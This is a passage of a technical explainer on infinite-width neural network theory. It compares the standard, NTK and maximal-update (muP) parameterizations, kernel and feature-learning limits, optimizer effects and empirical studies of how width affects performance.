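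SP can be any of these, depending on its learning rate. One step under SP moves a unit in a later hidden layer by about $\eta\sqrt n$ and the output by about $\eta n$, where $\eta$ is the whole learning rate. At width 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this gives the following.

| Learning rate | Value | Movement of a hidden unit | Movement of the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | Unstable |
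| One over root width | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | Unstable |
| One over width | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | Stable, kernel limit |
| Width to the power −3/2 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Trivial |

In every row, the output moves 100 times as far as the hidden unit, so no learning rate can make both movements of order one.

Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/width under SP but stayed constant under muP. Their theorem requires the output to stay bounded for every training sequence and every loss with a continuous derivative, so a particular SP network may remain stable at a larger rate and avoid the kernel limit.

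### The two kinds of limit

For any scaling in the family, we can work out how far one training step moves the features. For a layer between hidden layers, we multiply four factors:

- the gradient that reaches the layer, of size $n^{-g}$
- the learning rate, $n^{-c}$
- the layer's multiplier, which counts twice and gives $n^{-2a_l}$
- the number of aligned terms that each unit adds up, $n$

The movement is therefore $n^{-r_l}$, with

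$$r_l=g+c+2a_l-1.$$

The first layer sums a fixed number of inputs instead of $n$ terms, so the $-1$ drops out there. The gradient is as large as the output weights. These are the sum of their starting values, of size $n^{-(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1})}$, and the change from training, of size $n^{-(2a_{L+1}+c)}$. The larger part sets the gradient's size, so $g$ is the smaller of $a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}$ and $2a_{L+1}+c$.

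The features of the last hidden layer move by about $n^{-r}$, where $r$ is the smallest $r_l$. For muP, $g=1$ and every $r_l$ is 0. For NTP, and for SP with a learning rate of one over width, $g=1/2$ and $r=1/2$.

Stability rules out a negative $r$, since the features would blow up. It also requires the starting values to have the right size, and it puts two conditions on the output:

$$2a_{L+1}+c\ge1,\qquad a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}+r\ge1.$$

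The first condition keeps changes in the output weights from making the output diverge, and the second does the same for changes in the features. If neither condition holds with equality, the effects of both changes on the output vanish and the scaling is trivial.

According to the theorem, a stable and nontrivial scaling learns features if $r=0$ and has a kernel limit if $r>0$. This needs a proof because Yang and Hu define the two kinds of limit separately. In a feature-learning limit, the features of the last hidden layer change by an amount that doesn't vanish, for at least some training sequence, step and input. In a kernel limit, the output follows the kernel equation at every step, with the same kernel throughout. The definitions alone would allow a limit in which the features freeze but the output follows some more complicated equation, and the theorem rules this out.

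When $r>0$, the features move so little that the straight-line approximation behind the kernel equation becomes exact as the network widens.

When $r=0$, a network with tanh as its nonlinearity shows the conflict. Raising the learning rate moves the inputs to tanh proportionally further, but the outputs level off at 1 and −1. In a kernel limit, the change in the network's output would have to stay proportional to the learning rate, however large that rate got.

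The multiplier $n^{-3/4}$ from the start of the section gives $r=1/4$ in a network with one hidden layer, if we choose the learning rate so that the output moves by order one. Any positive $r$ gives a kernel limit, and feature learning requires $r$ to be exactly zero, so this network has a kernel limit. It approaches that limit slowly. At width 10,000 its features still move by about 0.1, ten times as far as under NTP, and the movement falls to 0.01 only at width 100 million.

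Feature-learning limits have zero output at initialization. If $r=0$, the second output condition makes $a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}$ at least 1, so each output weight is at most about $1/n$ in size. A random sum of $n$ such weights is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, which goes to zero as the width $n$ grows.

The theorem also rules out some plausible descriptions of an infinite-width limit. For example, the kernel equation with an added term quadratic in the error may describe a finite-width network well, but no scaling in the family has that equation as its infinite-width limit.

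For anyone who trains a network on one task and then adapts it to another, the kernel limit has a drastic consequence. Yang and Hu show that in this limit, pretraining followed by fine-tuning with a new output layer does no better than starting from random weights, even if the fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. (They tested this kind of transfer with word representations.)

Each kind contains many different limits. When $r=0$, some layers may learn while others, with $r_l>0$, stay frozen. For example, the first layer stays frozen if we only divide the output of an SP network by $\sqrt n$ and keep the learning rate constant. muP, along with its equivalent forms, is the only stable scaling in the family in which every layer changes as much as it can and the initial output weights also contribute to the change in the output.

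### How Tensor Programs compute a limit

Yang and Hu prove their results with Tensor Programs, a method Yang developed in earlier papers. It relies on the fact that the units of a layer in a very wide network behave like independent draws from one distribution at every step of training. We can therefore follow a single random variable instead of $n$ units.

The researcher first writes out training as a sequence of three kinds of operation: multiplying a vector by a random matrix or its transpose, applying a function to each entry, and averaging over the entries. The Master Theorem then gives the infinite-width version of each operation. In particular, averages over units become expected values.

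A linear network with one hidden layer under mean-field scaling is simple enough to do by hand. Each unit starts with independent random weights $u_0$ and $v_0$. Every step adds a multiple of $v$ to $u$ and the same multiple of $u$ to $v$, so after any number of steps

$$v=Av_0+Bu_0,\qquad u=Cv_0+Du_0,$$

with the same $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ for all units. The output is the average of $uv\,\xi$, and since $u_0$ and $v_0$ are independent with variance 1, this equals $(AC+BD)\,\xi$. A training step on the input $\xi$ replaces

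$$(A,B)\to(A,B)-\eta\chi\xi\,(C,D),\qquad (C,D)\to(C,D)-\eta\chi\xi\,(A,B).$$

We start with $A=D=1$ and $B=C=0$, and train on an input of 1 and a target of 1 with squared loss and $\eta=0.25$. The table below shows the first steps. Its last column gives the kernel limit from the same starting output, where the kernel stays at 2.

| Step | $A$ and $D$ | $B$ and $C$ | Output, mean-field limit | Output, kernel limit |
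|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.031 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.052 | 0.433 | 0.912 | 0.875 |

So four numbers can describe this infinitely wide network exactly. More generally, Yang and Hu show that an infinitely wide linear muP network with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and $d_o$ outputs behaves like a network with only $d+d_o$ hidden units and particular, nonrandom starting weights.

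Deeper networks are harder because training uses the random matrix $W$ between two hidden layers twice. The network multiplies by $W$ when it computes its output and by the transpose $W^\top$ when it sends gradients back. After one step, the features below $W$ contain a term $W^\top z$, where $z$ is the gradient from the layer above. The next forward pass then computes $WW^\top z$. For unit $\alpha$ this includes

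$$z_\alpha\sum_\beta W_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

Each square averages $1/n$ and there are $n$ of them, so the sum is about 1 and the unit gets back a full copy of its own gradient. We would have missed this term if we had treated $W$ as redrawn at random each time it is used. Tensor Programs track the term through any number of steps.

Yang and Hu compared the calculated limits with real networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, each trained from 100 random starts, and the loss curves agreed. The runs lasted only a few steps because the exact calculation soon requires too much computation.

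### What the theorem holds fixed

In the theorem, the width goes to infinity while the depth stays fixed, and the constants that $\Theta$ notation omits may depend on the depth. Suppose each layer at width $n$ departs from its limiting behaviour by a factor of $1+1/n$. Over ten layers, the combined departure vanishes as $n$ grows, but over $n$ layers the factors multiply to about 2.7. Networks whose depth grows with their width therefore need a separate analysis.

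The theorem also fixes the number of training steps before widening the network. Under NTP at width 10,000, one step moves the features by about 0.01. A hundred steps in the same direction would move them by 1, so the features needn't freeze if the number of steps grows like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width. Far fewer steps may be enough. Yang and Hu mention a toy model by Lewkowycz and colleagues in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows only like the logarithm of the width. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the training time in the toy model grows with the width. Yang and Hu defended fixing the number of steps first by citing evidence from 2020 that a fixed computing budget is better used on a larger model and a shorter run.

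The input dimension is also fixed. If it grew in proportion to $n$, the first layer would behave like any other hidden layer, and its muP exponents would be wrong.

The result also depends on the nonlinearity. The proof covers tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, and Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for nonlinearities in general, but it fails for linear networks. A linear network with one hidden layer can be in the feature-learning and kernel regimes at once. If we train only its first layer under mean-field scaling, the features move by order one, but the output still follows a kernel equation exactly because the output weights never change.

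Finally, the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, while engineers train most large networks with other optimizers.

### Adam and similar optimizers

The most common of these is Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. In the simplest version, called SignSGD, every weight moves up or down by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. The count of powers of $n$ above doesn't apply here, because it depends on small gradients causing small movements.

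Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, extend the classification to every optimizer that computes a weight's update from that weight's own present and past gradients, including Adam, RMSProp, Adagrad and gradient descent with momentum. They give each layer its own learning-rate exponent and add a fourth exponent, $d_l$, which rescales the gradient before the optimizer uses it. Adam needs this rescaling because its formula contains a small constant that prevents division by zero. Gradients shrink as the network widens, so without rescaling, the constant would eventually outweigh them and Adam would stop adjusting for their size.

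They again find exactly two kinds of limit. One, which they call the operator regime, is the counterpart of the kernel limit. The features still stay fixed during training, but the change in the output is no longer proportional to the error. For instance, if SignSGD trains on one example at a time, an error of 10 and an error of 0.1 change the output by the same amount.

The exponents for muP also depend on the optimizer, so someone who switches optimizers but keeps the old exponents is no longer using muP. Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate for weights between hidden layers stays constant as the width $n$ grows. Under Adam, it must fall like $1/n$, because each unit sums $n$ aligned changes, each as large as the learning rate.

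The case of SP under Adam is less clear. Yang and Littwin remark that its largest stable learning rate is of order $1/n$ and that SP then learns features, which they think may help to explain Adam's success. A rate of $1/n$ moves the hidden units by order one, but in the first step of SignSGD these movements match the signs of the output weights, which have size $1/\sqrt n$ under SP. The output changes by the sum of the $n$ products of movement and weight, which is about $\sqrt n$, or 100 at width 10,000. This violates their definition of stability. The remark seems to hold only if the features and the starting output weights align less strongly in practice than this calculation assumes.

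Yang and Littwin also estimate how fast wide networks approach their limits. Quantities such as the muP output differ from their limiting values by at most about $1/\sqrt n$ at width $n$, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, so making a network 100 times wider shrinks this bound about tenfold. They write down the neural tangent and muP limits for practically any architecture, but their proof that there are only two kinds of limit covers only multilayer perceptrons.

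### The same rule in terms of spectral size

Tables of exponents are hard to remember, and they change with the optimizer. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, replace them with one condition on the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, both the weights and each update must satisfy

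$$\|W\|=\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right),\qquad \|\Delta W\|=\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right).$$

The reason lies in the lengths of the layer's input and output. A list of $n_{\text{in}}$ values of size 1 has length $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, and the layer should turn it into $n_{\text{out}}$ values of size 1, which have length $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$. The matrix must therefore stretch the list by a factor of $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$. For the features to change by order one, the update to the matrix must stretch the list by about the same factor.

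For a matrix between two hidden layers of width 10,000, the typical sizes under muP are as follows.

| Measure | Starting weights | One update |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Frobenius norm (root of the sum of squared entries) | 100 | 1 |
| Spectral norm | about 2 | about 1 |

The familiar claim that the weights of a wide network hardly move is true by the first two measures, but by the third they change about as much as they can without blowing up. The results differ because a random matrix stretches vectors in all 10,000 directions by moderate amounts, whereas an update from one example acts only on the direction of that example's activations.

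The other scalings get some of these sizes wrong. The output layer of this network should have a spectral norm of about 0.01, but SP and NTP both start it at about 1. NTP also uses smaller learning rates, which give the updates between hidden layers a spectral norm of about 0.01 when it should be about 1.

Plain gradient descent satisfies the condition on updates if each layer's learning rate is proportional to $n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}$. If the starting weights also have the right size, the result is muP again. Other optimizers need different learning rates to meet the same condition. An engineer could also rescale every update to the required spectral norm, but computing the norm at each step takes a lot of computation.

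The argument assumes that updates don't exactly cancel existing weights or one another, that the nonlinearity roughly preserves the size of its input, and that the batch (the number of examples averaged in each step) doesn't grow with width. The batch size matters because an average over many examples can't align with every example's activations at once. Yang and colleagues tested the size of this effect in perceptrons of width 300 on CIFAR-10. Even with large batches, an update acted on the equivalent of fewer than 10 of 300 possible directions, and its alignment with the activations fell only slightly. They also trained perceptrons of various widths and found that, as width grew, the spectral norm of the weight change stayed constant under muP and shrank under NTP.

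## Does widening a network improve it under every scaling?

Widening a network usually improves it under muP, but under NTP it can help at first and then hurt. A wider network depends less on its random starting weights, which is good, but under NTP its features also change less during training, which is often bad. The experiments behind these claims date mostly from 2020 to 2024 and used models far smaller than current language models.

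### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu compared the limits on two tasks that depend heavily on learned features. One was Word2Vec, a 2013 method that turns each word into a list of numbers. A network with one hidden layer receives the average of the words around a gap in a sentence and learns to score the missing word higher than random words. After training, the hidden units' values for a word are that word's features.

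Yang and Hu tested these features with analogy questions, such as which word relates to "queen" as "man" does to "woman" (the answer is "king"). A program subtracts the features of "woman" from those of "man", adds those of "queen", and picks the word whose features best match the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on text8, which is 100 million characters of Wikipedia, and on fil9, a larger text that includes text8.

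| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, muP | Infinite width, kernel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

Quadrupling the width cut the distance to the muP limit from 1.73 points to 0.75 on text8, and from 2.21 to 0.76 on fil9. These gains are modest compared with the effect of more training text. Increasing the width from 256 to infinity added about 2 points, while switching from text8 to the larger fil9 added about 13.

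The zeros follow from the theory. In the kernel limit a word's features stay random, so the program in effect picks at random from the 71,288 words in text8's vocabulary that don't appear in the question. It answers correctly about 0.0014 percent of the time, whatever the learning rate. However, this test is unusually hard for a kernel because it uses only the hidden features, not the network's output. A network with frozen features could in principle predict missing words well and still score zero.

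Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* plots the same features for the names of American cities and states. In the kernel limit, the two groups are mixed at random. They partly separate at width 64 and clearly separate in the infinitely wide muP network.

Yang and Hu's other task was few-shot learning on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model gets one example of each of five characters, takes a few training steps on them, and then classifies new examples of the same five. Random guessing would be 20 percent accurate. Yang and Hu prepared the model with MAML, which repeats this exercise on many sets of characters and adjusts the starting weights so that the model classifies as well as possible after a few training steps.

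The kernel limit of a linear network with one hidden layer scored 41.68 percent, while a muP network with eight hidden units scored 64.54 percent. Wider muP networks came closer to the muP limit, which scored highest. All these networks were linear, and eight hidden units are enough for a linear function with five outputs, so the muP networks could represent exactly the same functions of the pixels as the kernel limit. muP's advantage therefore came from how the network responded to a single example of each character. The muP limit also scored higher than the kernel limits of ReLU networks, which can represent nonlinear functions.

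Yang and Hu tuned the size of the starting weights for each model, so we can just as well regard their finite networks as SP networks. An engineer who retunes an SP network at each width may therefore get much the same models as one who follows muP.

They used linear networks because the muP limit of a deep nonlinear network takes too much computation. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* studies deep nonlinear networks trained with a form of projected gradient descent, whose limit is easier to compute. On CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, this limit outperformed finite networks. This extends the result to deep nonlinear networks, although not to ones trained with ordinary gradient descent.

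### Image classifiers that get worse as they widen

Atanasov and colleagues compared the two scalings most directly. As they widened a small classifier from 64 channels, it got worse under NTP and better under muP. But they trained it on CIFAR-10 for only a few epochs (passes through the training images) and kept every other setting fixed, so we can't tell from this experiment alone whether the wide NTP networks would have caught up with more training or a better learning rate.

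Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) provide better evidence in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They used NTP throughout, chose networks large enough to fit every training example, and stopped each run when its test error was lowest. They first trained networks on 4,000 small synthetic photographs to tell dogs from horses. As the network widened, the test error fell and then rose toward the error of the infinite-width kernel. They also trained networks to tell whether the digit in a photograph of a house number was odd or even. Using only 1,000 training images for this task made it practical to reach width 4,096, and the error rose more clearly.

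Vyas and colleagues point out that an NTP network approaches the kernel as it widens, so if a finite network does better than the kernel, further widening must eventually make it worse. The theory doesn't determine the width at which this happens, and it may be too large to reach in practice. As the training set grew to hundreds of thousands of images, networks of width 16 and 1,024 improved at almost the same rate, and both faster than the kernel.

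Vyas and colleagues also trained the linear approximation of each finite network around its starting weights, which keeps the features frozen. As width grew, the approximation's error kept falling toward the infinite-width kernel's error, while the real network's error rose toward it at large widths. So the real network got worse because it was losing the benefit of feature learning.

### Why a network with frozen features still gains from width

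The frozen-feature models improve with width because they become less noisy. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) measured this noise in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* by training ReLU networks to fit polynomials. They controlled feature learning with the output multiplier $\alpha$, which is large for lazy networks. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 random training sets with 20 random draws of the starting weights.

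Ensembling averages the predictions of networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. With 20 networks, most of the error due to the starting weights cancels, so the drop in error shows how much of the original error was noise.

For a lazy network of width $n$, the result is

$$\text{test error}=\text{error of the infinite-width kernel}+O(1/n),$$

and the second term is positive once $n$ is large enough. A wide lazy network therefore always does worse than its own limit, and doubling the width roughly halves the shortfall. Random starting weights give a finite network a slightly wrong version of the infinite-width kernel, and a wider network has a more accurate version. The same network may still do much worse than one that learns features.

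Whether the noise matters depends on the number of training examples, $P$. With little data, the model does badly because it has seen too few examples, and the noise hardly shows. As $P$ grows this error shrinks, but the noise doesn't disappear, so the noise eventually dominates. For the polynomial task, the infinite-width kernel's error falls like $1/P^2$ and the noise is about $1/n$. They are equal when

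$$\frac1{P^2}\approx\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P\approx\sqrt n.$$

Ignoring constant factors, a network of width 10,000 reaches this point at about 100 examples. Making it 100 times wider raises that number only to about 1,000. In the experiments, the number of examples at which noise made up half the error grew roughly like $\sqrt n$.

The noise sets in this early because the task is easy for the kernel. If the infinite-width error falls as $P^{-\beta}$, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about $n^{1/\beta}$. At width 1,000, that is about 32 examples when $\beta=2$, but a million when $\beta=1/2$. Many realistic tasks have a $\beta$ below 2, so the $\sqrt n$ rule doesn't apply to them.

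More feature learning reduced the noise and delayed the point at which the noise became dominant. During training, the tangent kernel grows mainly in directions that help predict the targets. These directions depend on the task rather than on the random starting weights, so networks with different starting weights make more similar predictions.

On this task, the feature-learning networks beat the infinite-width kernel with moderate amounts of data. With enough data, all the finite networks, including a feature-learning network of width 1,000, did worse than the kernel, because their errors levelled off while the kernel's kept falling. The kernel differs from the feature-learning network in both scaling and width, so this comparison doesn't show that widening the feature-learning network would have made it worse. The formula above also holds for feature-learning networks if we replace the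 kernel's error with the error of the infinite-width feature-learning network.

In 2024, Atanasov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several narrow muP networks lowered the loss, but that a single wider network did better still. If noise had caused the whole difference, averaging enough narrow networks would have worked as well as widening one, so narrow muP networks must also share some systematic error that averaging can't remove.

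### How feature learning changes the benefit of more data

Vyas and colleagues also measured how quickly the error falls as the training set grows. They fitted each model's test error with a power law, $P^{-\beta}$ times a constant, where $P$ is the number of training examples. A larger exponent $\beta$ means the model gains more from extra data. The table below gives the exponents they found for the dog and horse pictures. The other columns follow from the exponents, assuming the power law holds over the whole range.

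| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Fall in error from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP network with 64 channels | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much | 8.3-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much | 4.4-fold |
| Kernel of the 64-channel network before training | 0.185 | 42 times as much | 3.6-fold |

The network's error falls with a larger exponent than the infinite-width kernel's, so the ratio between their errors grows with the number of training examples. If both had the same error at 1,000 examples, the kernel would have almost twice the network's error at a million.

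The advantage over the kernel's exponent of 0.213 was fairly robust. The network's exponent was 0.276 at width 16 and 0.279 at width 1,024. It was 0.310 without momentum, and 0.294 when each step used the whole training set instead of a small batch. Tripling the learning rate raised it to 0.333, and dividing the rate by ten lowered it to 0.262. These learning-rate results also fit the idea that more feature movement gives a larger exponent, although changing the learning rate may have other effects.

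Feature learning can change the exponent because it lets a network use additional examples to improve its features as well as its estimates of their coefficients. Kernel regression uses additional examples only to improve the coefficient estimates, since its features are fixed.

Vyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images, computing the tangent kernel at the end of each run, and using each kernel for regression on 500 images. The error kept falling as the original training set grew. Since the regression always used the same number of images, the extra data must have improved the features. When they instead computed the kernel after training on a fixed number of images and gave the regression more and more data, the regression error fell with a smaller exponent than the network's, so learning good features once was not enough to match the network.

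Atanasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a simplified mathematical model of their polynomial experiments. Strengthening the kernel by a fixed amount in the direction of the target lowered the error but didn't reproduce the different slopes of the networks' error curves. Letting the amount grow like $\sqrt P$ gave a better match.

Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the exponents differ on every dataset. Their main tests used only two classes and small images, partly because kernel computations require a lot of compute. They also used NTP, so all the feature learning in their networks came from finite width. Their results show that a finite network can beat its kernel limit, but they don't compare widening under NTP with widening under muP.

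### Do kernels ever do as well?

Kernels can come close to networks on simple tasks, and sometimes they do better. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) is one of several studies that compared networks with their infinite-width kernels on particular datasets, and Vyas and colleagues describe the findings as divided. Different exponents may explain some of the disagreement, since a kernel can match a network on a small dataset and fall behind on a larger one. But Atanasov and colleagues (2022) cite other experiments in which lazy training did better than feature learning on some tasks. Feature learning helps most when the answer depends on a few directions in the input, because the network can concentrate on them. The target in their polynomial task depended on only one direction.

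On harder image tasks, the kernel limits have done worse. Microsoft Research cites 2019 results in which they trailed ordinary convolutional networks even when computed exactly.

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that missing feature learning isn't enough to explain such gaps. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every feature a unit could learn. Suppose feature learning would move some units from an incoming weight of 1 to an incoming weight of 2. The last layer can get the same result by reducing the outgoing weights of units whose incoming weights are near 1 and increasing those of units whose incoming weights are near 2. Sernau thinks the optimizer is a more likely cause, because the usual kernel corresponds to plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

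Sernau tested this in a six-layer transformer trained for 40,000 steps on the web-text dataset C4. Sernau either kept the small multilayer perceptron in each layer or replaced it with one of three alternatives: the same perceptron with its first layer frozen, the usual tangent kernel at the same width, or a kernel that imitates a slightly modified version of Adam.

The usual kernel did worse than the frozen perceptron. Neither learns features in that part of the transformer, so a lack of feature learning can't explain the difference. The Adam-like kernel closely tracked the frozen perceptron over a range of widths, which suggests that the difference comes from the optimizer. This is good evidence that comparing a gradient-descent kernel with an Adam-trained network exaggerates the importance of feature learning.

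It is much weaker evidence that features don't matter. Showing that would require the Adam-like kernel to match the ordinary perceptron, whose features do change. Sernau expects the two to match at infinite width, but leaves the test to future work and calls the existing experiments "cursory".

The theoretical argument also ignores how unlikely a random unit is to have a useful feature. For a unit with 100 inputs, random weights have about a one in 20 million chance of pointing within 60 degrees of a particular direction. An infinitely wide layer contains such units, but a layer of width 10,000 almost certainly doesn't. The last layer can combine many badly aligned units instead, but it then has to learn more coefficients from the same data. Sernau argues that gradient descent on the last layer can make progress whenever feature learning could. That argument is about whether training gets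 stuck, not how many examples the frozen model needs or how well it predicts new ones.

The optimizer can't explain the gap that Vyas and colleagues found, because they trained the network and both kernels with the same optimizer and settings. It also can't explain the zeros on Word2Vec, because Yang and Littwin's result implies that features would stay frozen in the corresponding limit for Adam too, and the analogy test uses those features without any weighting from the last layer.

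## Why do networks in the standard parameterization still learn features?

The theory so far predicts that gradient descent on an SP network becomes unstable as the network widens unless the learning rate falls at least as fast as one over width, and that at such small rates the features of a very wide network barely change. Yet engineers train wide SP networks at larger rates, and the features change. The best current explanation is that the outputs do grow with width, but the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers and language models use, keeps this growth from destabilizing training.

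In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) searched for the best learning rate at each width, for perceptrons on handwritten digits and for small GPT-style transformers on web text. The best rate often fell roughly like one over the square root of width. Under that scaling, widening a network from 256 to 16,384 units divides the rate by 8, while a one-over-width rule would divide it by 64.

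The gap between theory and practice was larger in perceptrons with a single hidden layer, even when they were trained on each example only once. This is evidence against depth and long training as the explanation, although small departures from the limit can build up over many layers or steps.

### Can an early instability correct itself?

On a loss with curvature $S$, gradient descent multiplies the error by about $1-\eta S$ at each step, so it should diverge when the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/S$. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that networks can still train at somewhat larger rates, through what they called the catapult mechanism. The loss rises at first, but the large steps move the weights to a flatter region where $S$ is below $2/\eta$, and the loss then falls.

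Their analysis used NTP, and Haas and colleagues repeated it for SP. The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer, $f=u\cdot v$, trained with squared error on one example with input 1 and target 0. Let $S=|u|^2+|v|^2$, which is the tangent kernel at this input and roughly the curvature of the loss. One training step changes the output and the curvature as follows:

$$f\to f\,(1-\eta S+\eta^2f^2),\qquad S\to S+\eta f^2(\eta S-4).$$

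While $f$ is small compared with $1/\eta$, the error grows if the learning rate $\eta$ is above $2/S$. The curvature shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $4/S$. A catapult is therefore possible only between these two rates. Above $4/S$, the error and the curvature grow together.

In SP, the $n$ hidden weights have size 1, so $S$ starts at about $n$, and the catapult occurs at learning rates from $2/n$ to $4/n$. At width 10,000, the top of that range is 0.0004, which is 25 times smaller than $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.01$. The catapult could at best double the largest usable learning rate, but it can't change how that rate falls with width.

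In simulations with a target of 1, the largest stable learning rate did fall like $1/n$. Haas and colleagues found one exception in the equations, a narrow band of very large rates at which the loss decreases. But the band shifts with the current error and curvature, so the learning rate would have to fall within the new band at every step.

This rules out the catapult as a sufficient explanation, but the calculation covers only a linear network with one training example and squared error. Real networks can also recover in other ways. Haas and colleagues saw an early surge die down in some of their perceptrons as the activations became sparser. They add that such recoveries get harder with depth, because several layers can explode at once.

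### Does alignment fade in wide networks?

The other possible explanation, which Everett and colleagues raised in 2024, is that weight-activation alignment fades during a long run. This alignment is how strongly a weight update points along the activations it multiplies. If it faded until the sums over $n$ units grew like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, the network could tolerate a learning rate $\sqrt n$ times larger, which would account for the whole gap.

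To test it, Haas and colleagues split the change in a layer's values into two parts:

$$\Delta h=\Delta W\,x+W_0\,\Delta x.$$

The first part comes from the change in the layer's own weights, and the second from its starting weights $W_0$ acting on the changed activations from the layer below. For the first part, they divided the actual size of $\Delta W\,x$ by the largest size it could have had, given the spectral norm of $\Delta W$ and the size of $x$. They did the same for the second part. If the theory is right, these ratios shouldn't depend on width.

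The split between starting weights and updates matters because the starting weights are much larger, entry by entry. The alignment of the full weights with the activations therefore reflects mostly the starting weights, while the safe learning rate depends on the updates. The choice of norm also matters because, over many steps, the update accumulates directions unrelated to the current input. These directions raise the typical size of its entries, so a measure based on entry size can show falling alignment even when the update acts on the current input as strongly as before.

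Haas and colleagues measured the ratios in SP transformers during training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Alignment weakened over time but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. After the first step, for instance, the ratio for the output layer's update scaled as $n^{-0.08}$, so a 16-fold increase in width lowers it by about 20 percent. To explain the gap, the ratio would have to scale as $n^{-0.5}$, which would lower it by 75 percent for the same increase in width.

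Yang and Littwin remarked that SP under Adam is stable and learns features with a learning rate of $1/n$. This seemed to require that the features align only weakly with the initial output weights. Haas and colleagues found that the alignment was not weak, so the outputs should still diverge once the network is wide enough.

### Why growing outputs can be harmless

A classifier produces one output for each possible answer, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

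$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_i$ for the correct answer $i$. Language models use the same loss, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

The loss affects training only through $\chi$, its derivative with respect to the outputs. For the two losses this is

$$\chi_{\text{squared}}=f-y,\qquad \chi_{\text{cross-entropy}}=p-y,$$

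where $y$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Under squared error $\chi$ grows with the outputs, but under cross-entropy no entry of $\chi$ can exceed 1 in size, however large the logits are.

In an SP network of width 10,000 with a learning rate of 0.01, or one over the square root of the width, one step moves the hidden units by about 1 and the outputs by about 100, as we saw earlier. Under squared error, $\chi$ is then about 100, so the next step moves the hidden units by about 100 and the outputs by at least 10,000. Each update makes the next error larger, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, $\chi$ is still at most 1, and the next step moves the hidden units by about 1 again.

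Gradient descent uses only the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which stays bounded even when the prediction is confidently wrong. The loss itself is large in that case, roughly equal to the gap between the logits.

A bounded error isn't enough by itself, though. If we apply squared error to the softmax probabilities, the error is bounded, but the gradient passes back through the softmax, whose output barely changes with its inputs once the logits are far apart. The gradient can therefore vanish even when the answer is wrong. Haas and colleagues report that this loss doesn't allow the larger learning rates that cross-entropy does.

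### Three ranges of learning rate

Suppose the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so that a smaller $\alpha$ means a larger rate in wide networks. For an SP network with at least two hidden layers, trained by plain gradient descent with cross-entropy, Haas and colleagues find three regimes:

- For $\alpha\ge1$ training is stable, but the features freeze as the network widens.
- For $\tfrac12\le\alpha<1$ the logits grow without bound, while the activations and gradients stay under control. They call this controlled divergence.
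- For $\alpha<\tfrac12$ the logits, activations and gradients all diverge, and training fails.

Under squared error there is no middle regime, and training fails for every $\alpha$ below 1.

In the first two regimes, the logits move by about $n^{1-\alpha}$ and the features after the first layer by about $n^{1/2-\alpha}$. The table compares two widths, leaving out constant factors.

| $\alpha$ | Logit movement, width 10,000 | Logit movement, width 1,000,000 | Feature movement, width 10,000 | Feature movement, width 1,000,000 |
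|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3/4 | 10 | 32 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

At $\alpha=1/2$, a hundredfold increase in width makes the logit updates ten times larger but leaves the size of the hidden-feature updates unchanged. This is the only exponent at which the feature updates neither vanish nor diverge as width grows.

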